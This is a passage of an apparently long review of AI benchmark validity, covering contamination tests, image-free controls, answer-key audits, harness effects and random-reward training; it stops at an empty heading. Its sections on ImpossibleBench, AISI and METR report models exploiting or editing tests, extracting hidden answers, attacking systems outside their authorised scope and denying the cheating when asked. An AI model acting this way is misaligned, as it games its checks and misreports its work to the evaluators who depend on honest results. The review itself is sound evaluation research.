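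Zhang and colleagues had annotators look at three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then write new problems that also took that many steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a final audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. Since models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

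Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Fourteen annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both sets. They serve as a negative control because they can't have memorised GSM8k, but both are weak at arithmetic, so their scores may not reveal a modest difference in difficulty. The timed human trial was small. Treating its two averages as independent gives a standard error of about 0.39 problems for their difference, so GSM1k could be a tenth harder without the trial showing it.

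Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. This unevenness is stronger evidence than the checks on people that the two sets are similarly difficult. Harder problems should have lowered the scores of all models with similar GSM8k results, but some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the GSM8k test text (Spearman's *r*² = 0.36), as one would expect if they had trained on it.

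A model can have seen the old questions and still score no lower on new ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developer kept GSM8k out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The comparison therefore measures how much a score depends on the particular questions in the old test, not whether those questions were in the training data.

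It also doesn't remove the effects of practice. A model that trained on thousands of GSM8k-style problems keeps that advantage on GSM1k, because the new problems have the same style. The advantage can build up even if no questions leak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that researchers gradually select methods that suit a popular benchmark, much as they can overfit a validation set by using it repeatedly.

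### Small changes to familiar tasks

More recent work alters existing tasks instead of writing new ones. MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, then updates the reference solutions and scoring tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the MaxxBench comparison of original and altered tasks with two models in one harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

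The MaxxBench drops may reflect overfitting to the familiar tasks, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* argues, but the changed requirements may also simply be harder to meet. The two models fell by similar amounts (13.3 and 15.8 points), which is what harder tasks would produce. The new scoring tests may also be stricter than the old ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests that check answers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, and rescored agents on the same tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and GPT-5.2 from 69.0% to 51.6%. To attribute the MaxxBench drops to overfitting, one would want programmers or models that have never seen the original tasks to attempt both versions.

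Evidence that a model can recite a test does not depend on how hard the test is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, and let each one keep writing after it answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in its input. Counting only exact matches, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. Even exact matches can mislead. All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can work out one from the other.

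When the study marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, and ERNIE fell from first to last among the four models. This is harsh, because the model may well be able to solve many of the problems it has memorised. On GSM8k, the correction cut ERNIE's score from 91.21 to 17.21.

Another check for memorised questions hides one of the answer options and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran this check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with established benchmarks and newly generated questions. The new questions serve as a negative control because no model can have memorised them. The models correctly guessed the hidden option much less often on the new questions, but they still did so sometimes, probably because the options followed a pattern.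 Some of the correct guesses on the established benchmarks may also have come from such patterns.

### Questions without their inputs

Testers can also withhold something the model should need. If a model sees only the answer options, without the question, it should score no better than chance. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models a few solved examples without the questions, then more options to choose from. In 11 of 12 cases, the models clearly beat the score from always giving the most common answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites options-only accuracies of up to 70% on HellaSwag, where a model chooses among four continuations of a text and random guessing would give 25%. It also obtained 51% without the image or the question on a ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, a test about images from academic subjects, where random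 guessing would give 10%.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell them anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. That ratio is hard to interpret because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its score.

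Subtracting chance from both scores gives a fairer ratio. The table shows this ratio for GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks and for GPT-5.6 Sol on *OmniVCBench* (2026), a six-option test about figures from research papers on cells.

| Test | Study | Chance | No image | With image | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Asadi and colleagues | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
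| MedXpertQA-MM | Asadi and colleagues | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | Asadi and colleagues | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| OmniVCBench, 300 questions | *OmniVCBench* | 16.7% | 34.7% | 57.3% | 61% | 44% |

These models could thus get about half of their above-chance score without the image. They may have used clues in the wording, general knowledge of what such images usually show, or memorised answers. Removing the image rules out vision as the cause of the remaining score, but it doesn't distinguish among the other causes.

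Chance accuracy can be higher than the number of answer options suggests. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models given no images answered "0" to every question in one task and "3" to every question in another. They scored 51% and 43%, because those answers were often correct. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each question with two images that require opposite answers. A model that can't see the images and always gives the same answer to the same question gets exactly one of each pair right, so it scores 50%.

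Removing the image can also change how a model responds to the test. Without images, GPT-4o gave almost no answers in the format that *Beyond Correct Answers* required, so part of its apparent 65.6-point gain from seeing the images came from following the format more often. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) let models answer "Unknown" to yes/no questions about images. Most models' scores changed little when the images were moderately degraded and fell much further when they were absent, but some models also committed to an answer less often. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse without the image when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the prompt unchanged. Test makers often use that instruction to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some. Leaving the prompt unchanged makes a better matched control.

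Some models can get more from the text than others. On the OmniVCBench questions, two small models scored 13.7% without images, slightly below chance, so a tester who ran only those two would have concluded that the text held no clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, which could not process images, on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows how much a model can get from the questions when it is trained to exploit them, but not that the leading models got their scores that way. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* notes that a model need not use such a shortcut when it has the full question.

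For the same reason, the difference between the scores with and without the image is an imperfect measure of vision. If a model reads an answer from the image that it could also have guessed, the subtraction doesn't count that answer as vision. The difference also varies by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains, including X-rays and documents.

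Asadi and colleagues propose to clean a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), so many deletions may be due to luck. The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because every model answered them wrongly without the image. A model that tends to pick the same wrong option when it sees the image can score below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where guessing gives 20%. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning, but the choice of deleted questions affects that comparison too.

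### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Programming benchmarks usually score a solution with unit tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. An agent can pass by writing correct code or by exploiting the tests, for example by editing them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the unit tests of existing tasks to contradict the specification, the written description of what the code should do. A correct solution then fails, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification.

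Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes one expected result. For example, if the function *f* should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds the contradictory one, so *f*(2) has to equal both 4 and 5. No ordinary function can do that, but an agent can write one that returns an object programmed to count as equal to anything, or one that counts its calls and changes its answer on the second. Of the tasks, 349 come from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

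The agents could read and edit the tests, but Zhong and colleagues told them to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Hiding the tests brought pass rates on the impossible SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents flag a task for a human and quit reduced the pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

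This is a negative control for programming skill, since a skilled agent that doesn't exploit the tests scores zero. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been either unwilling or unable to exploit the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher pass rates, although newer Claude models exploited the tests less than an older one.

The altered tests can also be faulty. Zhong and colleagues kept an altered SWE-bench task only if the original correct repair and an empty one both failed its tests, which excluded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. Both repairs would also fail if the test file didn't run, so this check can't detect a broken file. If agents can't pass such a task even by exploiting the tests, including it makes them look more honest than they are. A positive control, such as a deliberate exploit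 that ought to pass, would catch this.

The wording of the instructions matters even more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict one. An agent told to follow the specification and pass all tests can't do both when they conflict, and it may sincerely take the tests as the authority on what the user wants. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, examined this by giving newer models 20 small tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told agents to implement the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never exploited the tests in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

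Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. With it, no model exploited the tests in any of the 280 attempts, though Gemini 3.6 Flash had done so every time before. Unclear priorities could explain much of the earlier behaviour, but the added sentence also told agents not to fit their code to the contradictory test, to leave that test failing and to report the conflict. The result therefore shows that the models could follow an explicit order, but it doesn't show that they had misunderstood the original task. Ambiguity also can't easily explain GPT-5's 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the prompt had told it to stop if the tests were flawed.

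Impossible tasks are also unlike most real work, where an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (2026) looks for exploitation in solvable programming tasks by comparing two sets of tests. The agent can see tests that check features one at a time, while hidden tests check whether the features work together as the specification requires. The measure is

Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>hidden</sub>,

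the difference between the two pass rates. *SpecBench* treats a positive Δ as exploitation of the visible tests. But making features work together can be harder than building each one, so an agent that has honestly done its best may also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. As with GSM1k, the two sets of tests would have to be equally difficult before the difference could be attributed to exploitation.

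## Audits of answer keys, transcripts and published studies

Altering a test can show that a score depends on something, but it often can't identify what. A score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show which failed repairs were actually wrong or which successful ones the model worked out itself. To find out, someone has to read the tasks and the model's work. Such audits can find causes that no experimenter had thought to vary, but their results depend on which cases the auditors read and how they judge them.

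### Answer keys that reject correct answers

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that the developers of an open-source project fixed. The model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix. The scorer then runs unit tests that the model hasn't seen, including those the developers wrote for their fix. These tests serve as the answer key, though the developers meant them to check their own repair, not every repair that would work. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates, and it kept 500.

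OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they found. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the problem report. In one such task, a repair to the Python tool pylint fails unless it contains a function named `get_annotation`, because the tests import it by that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the report doesn't describe. For example, one report describes one bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

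OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. A task whose tests reject correct repairs will almost always end up in such a sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which would be the overall rate if the other 362 tasks were sound. But a task whose tests accept wrong repairs is easy to pass, so o3 would tend to solve it every time and the audit would miss it. There are probably many such tasks, judging by how far scores fell under the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*.

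If no model could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum legitimate score would be 83.6%. This ceiling may partly explain why progress had slowed, with the best reported score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. The ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be passable.

A task that requires an unstated detail is also a rough negative control, since programming skill alone should not be enough to pass it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, a web framework, had added this parameter at about that time. The model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark,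 because the parameter appears in Django's release notes. A programmer familiar with later versions of Django could also have made the same guess.

OpenAI also tested for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this from a task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the conversations for leaks. Running the same procedure on tasks written after the models' training would have provided a negative control.

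OpenAI published one example per model. These examples are good evidence that some solutions were in the training data, but they don't show how much the leaked solutions raised scores. Therefore, OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it goes further than the evidence it published.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Of these, researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews also looked for tests that were too lax. Neither covered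 the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so it is unknown how many broken tasks the filter missed or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken.

The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Lax tests probably explain some of these passes, but the two reviews named them as the main fault in only about 30 and 69 tasks. For the other passes, either the model guessed or knew an unstated requirement, or the reviewers were too strict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' records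 of past changes.

### What models do during tests

Auditors can also read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. This definition does not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone.

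AISI's detailed analysis covers tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit what the model may attack. Another language model read the transcripts and marked rule violations. Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

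AISI regards its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model misses some cases. They are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely flags innocent actions, and AISI revised it several times to keep such errors rare. The rates count attempts to cheat rather than successes. People check the transcripts behind all of AISI's published capability results, and as far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any of them.

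AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating. This finding is compatible with the higher pass rates of more capable models on ImpossibleBench, because a weak model can try to cheat as often as a strong one but succeed less often.

Auditors have to look at the models' actions, because asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

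### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Auditors who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. This decision mattered a great deal when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the model six times on each, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

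METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
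|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The 11.3-hour figure scores cheating attempts as failures, so it may understate the model's skill, because the model may have been able to do those tasks without cheating. Scoring the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, so the result partly reflects its ability to exploit the tests. All three figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success in each.

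Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats as readily on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR had few of these to begin with, even after it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. The resulting interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

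If METR caught all the cheating, the time horizon for honest work should lie between the first and last estimates in the table, apart from sampling error, because an honest attempt in place of each cheating one would have either succeeded or failed. That range is wide, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

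Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR's usual rule lowers a model's score more the more often it cheats, so this ranking reflects both skill and the tendency to cheat. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help measure strong models, but METR will still have to decide how to score cheating on them.

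A model's tendency to cheat is hard to measure because the rate depends on the tasks. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The startup Gray Swan found rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 on its own scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude cheated much less often than Grok on both tests, but both rates were lower on Gray Swan's.

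OpenAI built another test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Even a score of zero may depend on the instructions, because one added sentence stopped all exploitation in Ozer and Nti's experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the cheating described in a METR report as examples from particular tasks and harnesses, not as estimates of how common cheating is.

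### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Both results were published on the same day in September 2026.

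In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises conversations that become too long (compaction). The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. ARC Prize published the scores for every setting, so readers can compare the harnesses at equal effort.

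| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The model and the effort are the same within each row, so the differences come from the harness or from chance. But the Provider Adapter alone doesn't account for Astra's high scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's scores on the benchmark's semi-private games. The 99.9% is therefore a result for Astra with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

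Astra scored 62.7% when it had to decide what to write down, so the score measures note-taking as well as puzzle-solving. This may explain why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. When the model doesn't reason privately, more of its thinking may end up in the notes, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, which also keeps private reasoning, Astra scored nearly the same at both settings.

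ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives them all the same interface. OpenAI objects that it trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards it makes them look worse than they are in ordinary use. A shared interface can handicap some models more than others. The Provider Adapter may be the better match for comparisons with people, who remember their earlier thinking without writing it down.

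The most widely spread comparison, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap remain, and these can be attributed to the difference between the models under those conditions. The other 37.2 points come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting. This split depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the harness first. The memory features added only 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, so starting with Sol's harness would probably credit the models with more of the gap.

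### Reviews of published studies

*Measuring what Matters* audited the construct validity of language-model benchmarks presented at six leading conferences up to 2024. Keyword searches reduced 46,114 articles to 2,189. A language model screened these and left 522, from which 29 experts selected 445 for review. The experts used a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark is said to measure, how its tasks are chosen and scored, and what evidence supports the claims made for it.

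Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the property their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most articles could not tell whether a gap between two models' scores might be due to chance.

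These figures describe what the articles reported. A benchmark may measure its property well even if its makers never checked. It may also measure it poorly despite the reported evidence, since the reviewers accepted some fairly weak evidence, such as a claim that the design captures users' intentions better. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Two of them read each article in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

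*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies that bear on whether developers could lose control of an AI system. The studies cover eight properties that could contribute to such a loss, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help). Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measures the property it names, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

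A study with an "insufficient" rating on any question counted as speculative. The other studies counted as weak or strong evidence, for or against the property, depending on their ratings and results. None of the eight properties reached the highest level in either direction. Uuk and colleagues rated six of them, including strategic deception, "weakly plausible", and gave loss of control overall the same rating. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had opposite results.

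Situational awareness was the only property rated "weakly implausible". It is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. The study with the strongest methods found evidence against models having it. Two others found evidence for it, but could not separate self-knowledge from memorisation. For example, a model that correctly states who developed it may be repeating its training data. Stricter scoring changes the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

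The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, it observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. METR's observation did not come from a controlled study, but it is a good reason not to apply the older rating to current models.

Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Most of the weak ratings reflect flaws in the studies, and a flawed study that fails to establish a danger does not establish safety. To establish safety, researchers would need negative results from tests that had passed a positive control. Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone can responsibly make such tests realistic enough for the most dangerous properties, so the evidence about these properties may stay weak even if models develop them.

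## Training experiments with random rewards and matched practice

Audits examine models after training, so they can rarely show which part of the training raised a score. Researchers who train models themselves can repeat the training with one part changed. In one kind of experiment, they give rewards that don't depend on whether an answer is right. In another, they give every model the same practice on a task before comparing the models.

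### Rewards from an answer key

Developers teach models mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which requires questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each question. The checker gives an answer 1 if its final result matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, then compares each answer's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the rest of its group:

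*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

*A*<sub>i</sub> is the answer's advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so training reinforces the reasoning in a correct answer even if that reasoning was faulty. If all eight answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

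GRPO also limits how far it moves a token's probability in one round, a technique called clipping. With a limit of 20%, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds 1.2 times its value at the start of the round.

Even when a model is rewarded for right answers, the reward also depends on whether the checker recognizes them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the correct answer. A model trained against a strict checker therefore also learns to write its answers the way the checker expects.

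### A placebo for correct feedback

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five reward rules. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
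|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| A box around the final result, whatever it contained | 13.8 |

The random reward is the placebo, because it contains no information about which answers are right. The fact that most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct shouldn't explain any improvement, because most of the penalised answers are correct too and the two effects should cancel. Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70% and found gains of 15 to 20 points. When they set it to zero, every answer got the same reward and the model didn't change.

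A simple theory predicts no gain from random rewards. Let *ρ*<sup>+</sup> be the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and *ρ*<sup>−</sup> the share of correct answers that don't. Gupta and Joshi explain that the useful signal is proportional to

*J* = 1 − *ρ*<sup>+</sup> − *ρ*<sup>−</sup>.

For a fair coin, both shares are 0.5 and *J* is zero, so the model should not drift in any particular direction. They cite code-generation experiments in which models learned nothing at *J* = 0.

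Models from other families behaved more as the theory predicts. Shao and colleagues repeated the training with eight more models, six of them from the Llama and OLMo families. Those six mostly showed little change or got worse with random or incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct ones. Two published methods described as needing little or no correct feedback also worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Researchers who tested such a method only on Qwen could easily have credited the method with gains that depended on a property of Qwen.

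### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues think that clipping gives random rewards a direction. Without it, a random reward is as likely to push a token's probability up as down. With clipping, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, GRPO drops the pushes that would move it further and keeps those that would move it back.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use an example to show why clipping favours tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never creates a net downward push on it, but does create an upward one whenever its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Over many rounds, random rewards should therefore make the model's most common behaviour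 even more common.

Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half of the actual 21.4-point gain.

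Shao and colleagues then induced the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In the opposite test, they withheld rewards from any answer that contained the word "python". Rewarding the answer box then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. Code is thus part of the explanation, and training probably strengthens other habits too. Shao and colleagues mention that models also learn to repeat themselves less.

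The evidence that clipping causes the gains is weaker. When Shao and colleagues switched it off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, but the runs became unstable and some still reached high scores by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that simpler algorithms left performance flat under random rewards, while GRPO and a related algorithm could raise or lower it considerably. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a toy problem of choosing among options. GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while a basic algorithm did not. This is evidence that GRPO has a bias, but not that the bias reliably improves reasoning.

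*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains. Chen, Li and colleagues derive bounds on clipping's effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their account, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which can help or harm depending on what the model already tends to write. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, contrary to Shao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues nevertheless put more weight on clipping in the 2026 revision of their paper than they had in 2025.

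### Memorised problems

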